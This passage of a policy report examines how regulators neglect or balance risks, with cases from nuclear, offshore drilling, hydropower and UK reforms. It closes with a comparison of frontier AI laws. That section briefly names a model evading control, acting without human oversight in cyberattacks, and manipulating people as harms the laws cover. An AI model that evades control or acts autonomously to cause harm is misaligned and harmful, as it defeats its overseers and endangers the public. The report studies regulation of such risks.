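When an agency neglects a risk because it lies outside its mandate, the simplest remedy is to add the risk to the mandate of the agency whose decisions affect it. Congress could, for example, make the NRC responsible for every toxic chemical at the plants it licenses. But agencies also neglect risks within their mandates. NHTSA was responsible for children's safety when airbags were killing them, and DOE was responsible for the chemical vapours at Hanford. A wider mandate therefore helps only if the agency works on the added risks.

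### Goals that are hard to measure

Almost every agency has several goals. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and approve good ones quickly. Congress has also given all agencies further duties, such as considering the environment, reducing paperwork and limiting burdens on small businesses.

Biber uses the multitask theory described earlier to predict which goals an agency will neglect. Two goals can be complements, where work on one makes the other easier, or substitutes, where it makes the other harder. Goals also differ in how accurately Congress or the president can measure results. An agency will tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. The Forest Service, for instance, must manage national forests for timber, recreation, wildlife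 and other purposes. Timber sales are easy to count, but rare animals are hard to find, and logging can destroy their habitat. The theory therefore predicts that the service will favour timber, and some observers have accused it of doing so.

This can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and its officials want exactly what Congress wants. As long as Congress can't be sure that officials share its goals, it will judge them by the results it can see, and they will have a reason to produce those results. Congress can summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing or cut the agency's budget, though it can't adjust officials' pay as finely as a private employer can.

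Chemical hazards would therefore be at a disadvantage if Congress simply added them to a radiation regulator's mandate. They are harder to measure than radiation, as with Hanford's tank vapours, and the same inspectors would have to divide their time between the two.

An agency could stop neglecting a goal by learning to measure it better. Biber doubts that many will, because some goals have no objective measure and an agency's sense of mission discourages innovation outside its main work. Congress can help by ranking the goals, but that settles only part of the conflict. The National Park Service, for example, must put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment, but it still has to decide how many roads are too many. Congress could also make the hard decisions itself, though it delegated them to save time. Splitting the agency is often impractical because its goals can depend on the same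 resource, as when one piece of forest supplies both timber and habitat. Biber's remaining options are to order the agency to develop better measures or to give another agency a say in its decisions.

### The core mission

An agency's ranking of its goals can last for decades. Under what Lee calls the core mission model, each agency should have a narrow focus. Supporters of this model advise Congress not to assign duties outside that focus, and advise agencies to spend little on any that Congress does assign. Lee objects that an agency that spends little on these duties may replace Congress's priorities with its own.

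People can continue to associate an agency with its original purpose after Congress gives it other goals. Most people still see the purpose of the Securities and Exchange Commission as protecting investors, although its 1934 statute allows it to make rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors", and in 1935 Congress told it to protect consumers as well when it regulated utility companies. They accept later duties that help investors, such as regulating investment advisers, which Congress added in 1940, but they have not accepted the foreign-bribery law mentioned earlier in the same way.

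Lee treats the benefits of a narrow mission for motivation, expertise and balancing goals as savings in the cost of coordination within an agency. This gives Congress a rough test, which is to assign a new duty to an existing agency if the extra cost of coordination inside that agency is less than the cost of coordination and duplication when the work is divided between agencies. Lee doesn't expect anyone to put accurate dollar figures on these costs.

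The most serious drawback of a narrow mission is that an agency may neglect an assigned duty until there is a crisis. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) notes that the Federal Reserve and several other bank regulators had duties to protect consumers before the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers concluded that the regulators had neglected these duties in favour of their main work, and in 2010 Congress moved the duties to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lee calls such neglect a regulatory gap, but this report does not, because the regulators had both the duty and the power to act. Congress can therefore close a gap by assigning a risk to an agency without reducing the risk.

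### Scores for 144 federal agencies

Carrigan tested the common belief that regulators perform worse when they have other work to do. He used grades that President George W. Bush's budget office, working with the agencies, gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Part of each grade was a score from 0 to 100 for how far the programme had met its goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money. He called an agency a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

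| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

After adjusting for budgets and political leanings, Carrigan found that multiple-purpose regulators scored 9.5 points below the other agencies, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 17 points. The difference was the same when he compared agencies within the same department. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports in its review of Carrigan's later book that these regulators scored 32% lower than agencies that only regulate, but the figures in the table give a difference of 24%.

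Within multiple-purpose regulators, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0, against 48.2 for the other programmes. This gives little support to the popular explanation that officials sacrifice regulation to their other work, since regulatory programmes should then score lower. The averages do not rule out neglect, because some agencies may have sacrificed regulation while others sacrificed something else.

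The second explanation is that conflicting goals confuse the staff. In a federal survey, 29% of employees at multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Adjusting for this difference narrowed the performance gap by only about 14%, and by almost nothing when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

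Combining different kinds of work did not always go with low scores. Carrigan ran the same test on six other types of programme, and only agencies that combined other work with services delivered directly by federal employees did significantly worse.

The grades are an imperfect measure. Agencies with a conservative reputation got higher marks from a Republican White House, which is why Carrigan adjusted for political leanings. An agency with easy goals can also meet them without reducing any risk much. The comparison doesn't prove that combining tasks caused the low scores, because Congress may combine tasks when a problem is already difficult.

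Carrigan's study is about mixing regulation with other kinds of work, so it also does not test whether one agency can handle two risks. An agency that regulated both radiation and chemicals and did nothing else would be in the highest-scoring group, because all its programmes would be regulatory.

### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan thinks governments often combine tasks in a single agency because the tasks depend on each other, and that coordinating them remains difficult there. Much of his evidence comes from the Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department with about 1,600 employees. It leased offshore oil fields to companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

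A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the bureau because its three missions conflicted. Critics argued that an agency could not police oil companies properly while it helped them expand and collected revenue from them. Reports by the department's inspector general that some employees had accepted improper gifts from the industry seemed to support the critics.

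The department had combined these tasks in 1982 to solve earlier problems. Before then, the U.S. Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected the revenue, but as a scientific body it paid too little attention to the money. It also coordinated poorly with the Bureau of Land Management, which shared responsibility for offshore oil. The new service put leasing and safety in one division and revenue collection in another.

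Carrigan found that this separation limited the conflict between revenue and safety. Most of the service's problems before 2010 concerned revenue, and he traced them to poor coordination between the two divisions. If he is right, moving revenue collection to another agency would have done little to prevent the spill.

Carrigan's evidence on leasing and safety is less reassuring. The Cato Institute's review of his book says Congress almost abolished the Minerals Management Service in the 1990s, then passed a law in 1995 to encourage drilling in deep water. Leasing grew, and the revenue helped secure the service's future. Carrigan argues that the service favoured development over safety because politicians and the public wanted more oil, but he accepts that combining the two tasks in one division made this easier. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same Congress, and perhaps budget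 cuts if it resisted, but it would have gained nothing from selling more leases.

### Regulating an industry while promoting it

An agency responsible for two risks can compare the deaths from each, but one that both regulates and promotes an industry has to weigh deaths against production. The agency sees production figures every month, whereas serious accidents may be decades apart, so Biber's theory predicts that it will neglect safety even if its officials care about it.

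A safety regulator should still give an industry's output some weight. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a rule of strictness *x* leaves 100(1 − *x*)² deaths a year from the target risk and has a financial cost as bad as 100*x*² deaths. There are no side effects. If the agency multiplies the cost by *v*, it chooses

*x* = 1 / (1 + *v*)

| Weight on cost *v* | Strictness *x* | Deaths | Cost, in equivalent deaths | Total |
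|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 44 | 11 | 56 |

An agency that promotes the industry and counts the cost twice allows 19 more deaths than one that counts it correctly. But in this example, an agency that ignores the cost does more harm overall. The case for separating safety from promotion therefore depends on how much promotion raises *v*, and a regulator with no duty to promote the industry should still consider costs.

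In 1974, the United States separated the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. Critics had complained for years that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster, and they blamed its duty to promote the industry. The Energy Reorganization Act gave safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power but left its focus on radiation unchanged. The NRC had been free of that duty for over a decade when acid gas killed a worker at Sequoyah Fuels, a plant it regulated, in 1986. A presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC.

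Japan had a similar debate after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and critics thought this had made the agency too friendly with the power companies. In 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside that ministry.

Carrigan uses the Japanese case mainly to show what reformers believed and doesn't examine the agency's decisions in detail. The ministry's dual role cannot be the whole explanation. The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside the ministry, told companies in its 1990 design guidelines that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, which is what happened at Fukushima.

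Famous disasters are also a biased sample, because regulators that have conflicting duties but no disaster attract little attention. The FAA, for example, has a statutory duty to encourage both civil aviation and its safety, yet fatal airline accidents in the United States have become rare. The duty to encourage aviation may be another reason the FAA refused to require child seats, since making family trips more expensive would have discouraged flying.

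### The Coast Guard in the Department of Homeland Security

Adding a new goal can also take resources away from an agency's existing goals. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by merging 22 agencies, some of which had duties unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard, the department's largest bureau, also rescues people at sea, inspects ships and enforces rules against oil pollution.

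Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that President Bush stood to gain from the neglect of these other duties. He first opposed the new department, then proposed one much larger than Congress had been considering. The agencies that moved into it took on security work without enough extra money, so they had to take resources from their older duties. This served some of the president's domestic priorities unrelated to terrorism. Cohen and colleagues think earlier presidents also used reorganisations to gain control over functions unrelated to the stated purpose, and cite President Carter's creation of the Department of Energy.

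The Coast Guard's experience partly supports this account. In *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, Cuellar describes how new missions and budget changes constrained the agency's regulatory work. Legislators from both parties had expected this and had tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the Department of Homeland Security.

However, much of the shift came before the merger. Stubbs (2002), in *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success*, reported that port security had grown from less than 2% of the Coast Guard's activities before the attacks to 56% afterwards, before the new department existed. The Coast Guard might have neglected the same duties even if it had stayed in the Department of Transportation. The best evidence against the merger would be that regulatory work did not recover after the emergency.

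Senator Ted Stevens proposed barring the Department of Homeland Security from substantially changing the Coast Guard's ability to carry out its non-security missions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that published Stubbs's report, objected that separating the missions would make it harder for the agencies to work together. Congress included a similar protection in the final law. Such a rule can preserve the Coast Guard's ships and legal powers, but commanders still have to decide each day whether a ship guards a port or inspects a tanker.

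### When a broad mandate helps

Merging agencies does not automatically make them work together. In *Functional Government in 3-D*, Camacho and Glicksman (2014) treat centralisation, overlap and coordination as separate choices. They criticise President Obama's 2012 proposal to merge six business and trade agencies. He wanted to reduce duplication and improve coordination, but the new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap. They also suggest organising different functions in different ways. At a nuclear site, for example, one body could collect all the data on radiation and chemicals while separate agencies enforced the limits.

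In the earlier model, the case for a broad mandate is strongest where one decision determines both risks, as with the choice of a disinfectant for drinking water, and where separate agencies would almost ignore each other's risks. A broad mandate also works better if officials can measure both risks in similar terms, as EPA does when it adds the cancer risks from radiation and chemicals at a Superfund site. The new duty needs its own money and specialists, and the specialists need enough standing to challenge the agency's original profession. Without that support, chemical safety at a radiation agency could easily end up like the vapour programme at Hanford.

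Congress can more safely add risks to a regulator's mandate than duties to promote an industry. It can require a regulator to consider an industry's value without making the regulator's leaders responsible for the industry's growth. But if two risks arise from separate decisions and would compete for the same inspectors, separate agencies will probably do better, as long as each has a reason to consider the other's risk.

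## How separate agencies are made to take account of each other's risks

Freeman and Rossi sort the American methods of getting separate agencies to weigh each other's risks into duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and management by the president. These methods differ mainly in how serious the consequences are for an agency that ignores the others.

The earlier model of one rule and two risks shows what such trouble can achieve. A regulator that counts only its target risk chooses the strictest rule, *x* = 1, and 60 people a year die from the side effect. Now let a neighbouring agency, which counts only the side effect, recommend a looser rule. Refusing means paperwork, delay and perhaps a lawsuit, which the regulator dislikes as much as *K* deaths from its target risk. It will therefore accept any recommendation that adds no more than *K* of those deaths. If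 the neighbour asks for the loosest rule the regulator will accept, the results are:

| Cost of refusing *K* | Strictness *x* | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 41.2 |
| 14 | 0.63 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 55.1 |
| The neighbour has a veto | 0 | 100.0 |

Even if a regulator's officials care nothing about deaths outside its mandate, a penalty of only 5 for refusing brings total deaths close to what the regulator would achieve by giving those deaths half weight. But too much pressure creates the opposite error. A neighbouring agency with a veto and no interest in the target risk blocks the rule, and more people die than if nobody had consulted that agency.

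### Duties to consult

Freeman and Rossi distinguish five grades of consultation, from weakest to strongest:

| What the deciding agency must do | American example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may consult | EPA may ask any federal agency about a pesticide it is registering |
| Consult | An agency whose project might endanger a protected species must consult the federal wildlife agencies |
| Reply in public | EPA must publish timely comments from the agriculture and health departments on its pesticide rules, with its response |
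| Follow the advice or justify refusing | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must do this when it licenses a hydropower dam |
| Get the other agency's consent | The Interior Department needs EPA's consent for rules on coal-mining waste |

The official status of one agency's advice to another doesn't always show how much force it has. The wildlife agencies' opinion on an endangered species is officially advice, but an agency that disregards it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the opinion can work like a veto. The National Environmental Policy Act also requires agencies to gather comments from others, but an agency may still go ahead once it has studied the environmental damage.

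Congress can also let one agency set a limit that another must follow. For example, EPA sets standards for radioactive releases from nuclear waste repositories, and the NRC's licensing decisions must be consistent with them. Such a limit has the weakness the court saw in *Calvert Cliffs*, because it doesn't account for any harm below it.

When a decision needs the consent of two agencies, either can block it, so an interest group that opposes action needs to win over only one of them. EPA and the Commerce Department, for example, must both approve state plans to protect coastal waters.

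### The hydropower test

A dam operator earns more by releasing water when electricity is expensive, which can leave too little in the river for fish at other times. FERC licenses dams that the federal government does not own, and for a long time it focused mainly on the power they produced. In 1986, after complaints in Congress that FERC gave environmental harm too little weight, the Electric Consumers Protection Act changed the agency's duties. Kay and Cohen write for the Native American Rights Fund that FERC must now give "equal consideration" to energy conservation, fish and wildlife, recreation and environmental quality.

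The same act gave other agencies a means of pressing FERC to comply:

1. Federal and state fish and wildlife agencies recommend conditions for the licence, such as a minimum flow of water.
2. If FERC thinks a recommendation conflicts with its legal duties, it must try to resolve the disagreement and give due weight to the other agency's expertise.
3. If FERC still refuses, it must publish findings that justify the refusal. A court can review them.

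The best-known study of this arrangement is *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), by J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman. It treats environmental protection as a secondary mandate, a duty that Congress has assigned but that lies outside the agency's main work. Congress cannot follow every licence, but the wildlife agencies can, and they know enough about rivers to challenge FERC's reasoning. DeShazo and Freeman argue that Congress can therefore get an agency to attend to a secondary mandate by empowering others to lobby it, which they call "lateral legislative control". According to Freeman and Rossi, the 1986 act made licensing decisions harder to reach and so made it harder for FERC to disregard the other agencies, a difficulty represented by *K* in the model.

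The duty to give "equal consideration" is weaker than it sounds. In a court brief defending a licence, FERC (2020) argued that the law requires it to consider every aspect of the public interest, "not to set particular resource goals". On this reading, FERC can consider a fish population carefully and still give most of the water to the turbines. Courts can more easily enforce the duty to justify each refusal, because they can check whether FERC published its findings and whether those findings make sense.

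FERC seems to have changed its behaviour. By the early 1990s, hydropower companies were complaining that it had overreacted to criticism in Congress and was burdening them with consultation. But complaints about procedure don't show how much weight FERC gave to fish. Comparing licences from before and after 1986 would also be unreliable, because public concern about rivers was growing and states were gaining influence through their powers over water quality. Comparing dams licensed under the same law would help more, but wildlife agencies probably press hardest where a dam does most damage, and FERC might have imposed stricter conditions on those dams anyway.

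Hydropower licensing offers the long series of similar decisions needed to test for discounting. A researcher would need to compare dams that did similar damage and produced similar amounts of power, but where wildlife agencies pressed FERC more or less hard, perhaps because some regional offices had more staff. If licences were stricter where the offices were better staffed, that would be good evidence that pressure mattered. But the evidence would be about a neglected duty more than an outside risk in the strict sense, because Congress had made protecting fish part of FERC's own job.

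Gas pipelines offer a rough contrast to dams. The legal scholar Alison Gocke found that FERC has generally given climate change little weight when deciding whether to approve pipelines. FERC doesn't have to adopt or refute other agencies' climate recommendations on pipelines, so her finding fits the argument about lobbying, though pipelines and dams differ in many other ways.

Consultation also makes licensing slow. Marten Law's *Hydropower relicensing set to triple prompting push for reform* lists the main causes of delay as the number of statutes, the requirements for public participation and the involvement of up to eleven federal agencies, along with states and tribes. The LPPC, a group of large public power utilities, supports H.R. 9337, a bill that it says would keep the process focused on a project's demonstrated effects. Companies benefit from faster licensing, but such a rule could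 also weaken the wildlife agencies where harm is likely but hard to prove.

### Agreements and joint rules

Agencies more often coordinate through a memorandum of understanding, like the ones that divide responsibility for hazards at nuclear plants between the NRC and OSHA. Freeman and Rossi describe agencies using these memoranda to settle who does what, arrange to share information or set up joint work. Courts generally won't enforce them, so an agency that breaks one may annoy its partner but otherwise loses little.

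In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in permitting power lines across federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that set deadlines and required a single shared record. It also replaced the Department of Energy as coordinator with a *lead agency*, usually the department that managed most of the land. The White House's environmental council took part in the negotiations, which probably gave the agencies more reason to keep their promises.

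An agreement can even lead an agency to give less weight to an outside risk. Once officials have agreed that another agency will handle chemical hazards, they may stop thinking about those hazards. This does no harm if the other agency does the work and the two agencies' decisions don't affect each other's risks. Otherwise, the agencies need to set out in the agreement how they will warn each other about side effects.

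Two agencies issuing a joint rule have to settle their disagreements before publishing, because they write one text and each can hold the other to it. President Obama asked EPA and NHTSA to do this for cars in 2009. EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases in grams per mile, while NHTSA set fuel economy in miles per gallon, and each had its own computer model and rules for carmakers that fell short. The standards they issued in 2010 let a manufacturer satisfy both agencies with the same fleet, and were expected to produce an average of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016.

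The two agencies also had to discuss crash deaths. NHTSA relied on a study by Charles Kahane, which suggested that stricter standards would lead to smaller, more dangerous cars. EPA preferred another study, and critics pointed out that Kahane had used data from cars without the latest safety equipment. The agencies eventually agreed that the effect would probably be smaller than Kahane had estimated. EPA thus had to answer a detailed argument about crash safety, a risk outside its mandate. The published rule doesn't show whether EPA would have accepted a weaker standard if the danger had been large.

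Joint rules are uncommon. Freeman and Rossi count 139 in 2010, or 3.9% of all federal rules that year. They take a great deal of staff time. The president backed the car standards, and agencies in serious conflict need somebody who can decide between them.

### White House review

The president gets agencies to consider each other's risks mainly through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies send OIRA their plans each year, and OIRA passes them on to other agencies that might be affected. Later it receives drafts of significant rules and invites other agencies to comment. The review now covers the NRC, so EPA could learn about an NRC rule that would lead utilities to burn more coal, and object to it.

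OIRA can therefore see conflicts that no single agency would notice. But it usually sees a draft late, when the agency may be unwilling to change its mind. The annual plans arrive earlier, though Freeman and Rossi were not sure that OIRA put much effort into using them to coordinate agencies.

Bagley and Revesz (2006) argued in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, a draft article, that OIRA had largely neglected coordination. President Reagan gave the budget office its reviewing role in 1981 to harmonise agencies' work and to check their supposed zeal for regulation. According to Bagley and Revesz, OIRA mostly focused on checking that zeal. It asked whether a rule's costs exceeded its benefits but not whether a stricter rule would do more good. It gave less scrutiny to repeals, and it generally did not review decisions to do nothing.

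Critics of OIRA cite a 2003 General Accounting Office report, which found that OIRA had significantly changed 17 rules in a year, 14 of them from EPA. Six of the EPA rules lost provisions or had them delayed. These numbers fit the criticism, but EPA writes many of the government's most expensive rules, so a neutral reviewer might also have spent much of its time on them.

Bagley and Revesz see no good reason to expect agencies to regulate too much rather than too little. Supporters of review argue that every agency wants to spend too much on its own goals, so a reviewer with no programme to defend should restrain it. But in the earlier model of a rule with an ancillary benefit, the agency that ignored the benefit regulated too little, and a reviewer who asked only whether benefits exceeded costs would not correct this. Reviewing rules also could not have corrected EPA's failure to require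 plans for ammonium nitrate, because there was no rule to review.

### A national risk board

A separate body could look for missing rules as well as review proposed ones. In *Administrative law and risk regulation*, Wiener proposed a national risk or safety board in 2021, after the pandemic had exposed how poorly divided government agencies handled connected crises. The board would scan for new risks, look for gaps between agencies, advise on priorities and study trade-offs that cross agency boundaries. Agencies now usually review their own past rules, if they review them at all. Wiener also wanted an expert body or a group of agencies to compare many past rules at once and check which forecasts of costs and benefits had been right.

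Such a board would make it harder for an agency to claim that nobody had told it about a side effect. But the board Wiener describes would provide expert advice and coordination, without the power to make an agency follow the advice. The FAA's refusal to require child seats may have been right, but it shows that an agency can reject advice even from a respected body like the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress could strengthen a risk board by requiring agencies to respond publicly to its findings, as EPA must respond to comments on its pesticide rules.

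### The case for deliberate overlap

Congress can also give agencies overlapping mandates in case one of them fails. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this in 1969, comparing government to a machine that engineers make reliable by adding backup parts.

Suppose an inspector misses 20% of dangerous faults. If a second inspector misses the same share and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But inspectors with similar training tend to overlook the same things. If half of the faults each one misses are faults that neither could ever find, the two together will miss about 11%. Each may also take less care because they rely on the other. If this raises each inspector's miss rate above about 45%, the pair will do worse than one careful inspector, even if their mistakes are independent. Landau's argument therefore works best when the agencies have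 different methods and expertise, and when each can be blamed for what it misses.

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, made a different argument in 2006. He said Congress can use overlapping jurisdiction to make agencies compete, which gives them a reason to invest in expertise. Camacho and Glicksman argue that overlap also protects against weak enforcement and capture by industry. Their example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* is car exhaust. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits than EPA's if EPA grants a waiver, and other states may then adopt them. If EPA becomes too lenient, California can still act.

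But California's vehicle emission standards can serve as a backup to EPA's only if EPA grants the state a waiver. In 2019 EPA withdrew the waiver for greenhouse gases, arguing that a second set of standards raised carmakers' costs. Camacho and Glicksman replied that duplication had caused few problems so far, because enough states had adopted California's rules to make a large market. They accept that overlap generally raises costs for companies and governments, and that people who weigh those costs differently might reach another conclusion.

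Overlap also lets companies look for the most sympathetic regulator, so a second regulator offers protection only if it cannot block the first. Freeman and Rossi cite reports that large banks sought out sympathetic regulators around the 2008 financial crisis. The banks' appeals to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve seem to have hindered the agency that insures bank deposits when it tried to change the terms of many mortgages.

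### Britain's nuclear taskforce

In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of its competition authority, to review nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that as many as six regulators could oversee one defence project, with none in charge. Any one of several regulators could halt a project, and nobody had clear authority to settle their disagreements. The taskforce also blamed the government's slow decisions and companies that seldom challenged excessive demands.

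One of its examples comes from Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, where workers had to remove asbestos from a highly radioactive building. A specialist contractor planned the work with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and asbestos experts from the Health and Safety Executive. After four years of progress, the approved plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The company responsible for the site had to get its own asbestos licence, although the contractor already had one. This took a year and cost about £8.5 million but did not change the work.

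The case studies are hard to check because Fingleton gives no references for the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly. Some delays may also come from companies' own caution. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided a cheaper way of building because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said nobody had asked.

The taskforce found a better example at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Since 2014, senior people from the site's operator, two regulators and three government bodies have met every three months to remove obstacles to cleaning up old ponds and silos. Fingleton credits the group with speeding up the removal of dangerous fuel. Similar groups elsewhere did less well, perhaps because they had no equally urgent problem that everyone agreed on.

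Fingleton proposed two remedies. Regulators should immediately choose a lead regulator for each major project, normally ONR. Parliament should then create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members. It would have the final say on major decisions about safety, security, the environment and planning, and could settle disputes and direct other regulators. It would also set guidance on how much risk to workers, the public and the environment is acceptable. Existing bodies would still handle day-to-day enforcement.

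A commission of this kind could compare risks that different regulators now handle separately, and its decisions would bind those regulators, unlike the advice of Wiener's board. But its chair would be the chief nuclear inspector, who runs ONR and may give more weight to familiar hazards, even though Fingleton wanted the members to have varied experience, including in environmental protection. One of the commission's secondary duties would be to promote speed and cost-effectiveness, which could lead it to give more weight to cost, as a duty to promote an industry can.

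Fingleton also wanted no more than one regulator for each type of hazard, and he recommended merging ONR with the defence nuclear regulator. This would stop them from applying separate rules to the same equipment, but it would not remove the trade-offs between hazards. At a place like Winfrith, removing asbestos more slowly and carefully may protect workers' lungs but expose them to radiation for longer. Somebody would still have to choose between a plan that suited the asbestos regulator and one that suited the radiation regulator.

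Following the same principle, the taskforce considered moving the regulation of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR. It heard objections that the overlap caused fewer problems here, that the change would disrupt the Environment Agency, and that a commission might make the change unnecessary. Another was that the agency's staff who deal with pollution and habitats might lose touch with nuclear sites. This last objection matters most for risks outside a regulator's mandate, because those staff can notice when a measure against radiation damages a river.

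According to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), the Chancellor accepted the review's recommendations in principle in the November budget, and the Prime Minister then accepted them all and promised legislation. UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) describes the fuller plan published in March 2026, under which ONR becomes the default lead regulator for nuclear fission and the government will legislate for the commission. The government aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament's timetable allows.

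The government was more cautious about habitats. Fingleton had proposed letting developers make a substantial payment into a nature fund instead of studying and reducing the damage at each site. The March plan promises another way to comply with the habitat rules for defence projects, where national security requires it, and relies on an existing restoration fund and wider environmental plans for other projects. A payment would make developers take full account of the damage only if it were at least as large as the cost of that damage.

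ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, has welcomed the lead regulator model as a way to avoid duplicated work. S&P Global reports that he pointed to the joint assessment of new reactor designs, which regulators have been refining for nearly 20 years. But ONR's new role does not give it the other regulators' legal powers, so until Parliament creates the commission, ONR can lead them only with their cooperation.

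## Which risks AI laws cover and which they leave out

Legislators have begun to make public bodies responsible for the risks of artificial intelligence, as they once did for nuclear hazards. They are mainly concerned with *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which most of these laws identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI models. California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union covers the same models under its AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set federal rules and override the state laws.

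The state entries in the table below are based on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed. The federal entries are based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

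| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | As California | As California | "Systemic" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | As California, plus help with cyber weapons |
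| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | As California | As California | No number | As California |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those above 10²⁶ operations; more duties depending on revenue and AI spending |
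| Main exclusions | Information already public; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | California's, plus university research and falls in share value | California's, plus falls in share value | Military and national security uses; possibly models never marketed in the EU | California's, plus falls in share value |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

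Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The code names four systemic risks: the kinds of weapons on California's list, loss of control, cyber offences and harmful manipulation.

### Where the definitions put the boundary

The state laws define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words. A risk qualifies only if it meets two conditions, one about what the model does and one about how much harm follows.

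Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write software that disables a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and their weapons clause leaves out cyber weapons. Because the criminal is in charge, the attack probably falls outside their definition. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the model provided help that was not publicly available. If the model launched the same attack on its own, the state laws would cover it too.

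The harm must also come from a single incident. A model that contributed to 51 deaths in one incident would reach the threshold, but a model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 100 separate incidents, or 4,000 in total, would not.

Even the meaning of "property" varies. All four American texts include intangible property, but three of them expressly exclude a fall in a company's share value. If an attack cost $200 million to repair and reduced the victim's share value by $3 billion, a lawyer could argue in California, but not in New York, that the loss exceeded $1 billion.

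These laws do not cover many familiar complaints about AI. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the American definitions do not. A developer that has signed the code must therefore study whether its model can manipulate people on a large scale, but it need not tell California what it finds unless the manipulation could lead to one of the harms listed in California's law.

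Legislators changed the scope of these laws while drafting them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

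The amendment that New York's governor signed in March 2026 dropped the prohibition and extended the law to smaller disasters by halving the number of victims required. It also narrowed what developers must report. In the New York State Senate's earlier text, an event counted as a "safety incident" only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, so the law covers fewer of the warnings that might come before a disaster.

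### Who has to comply

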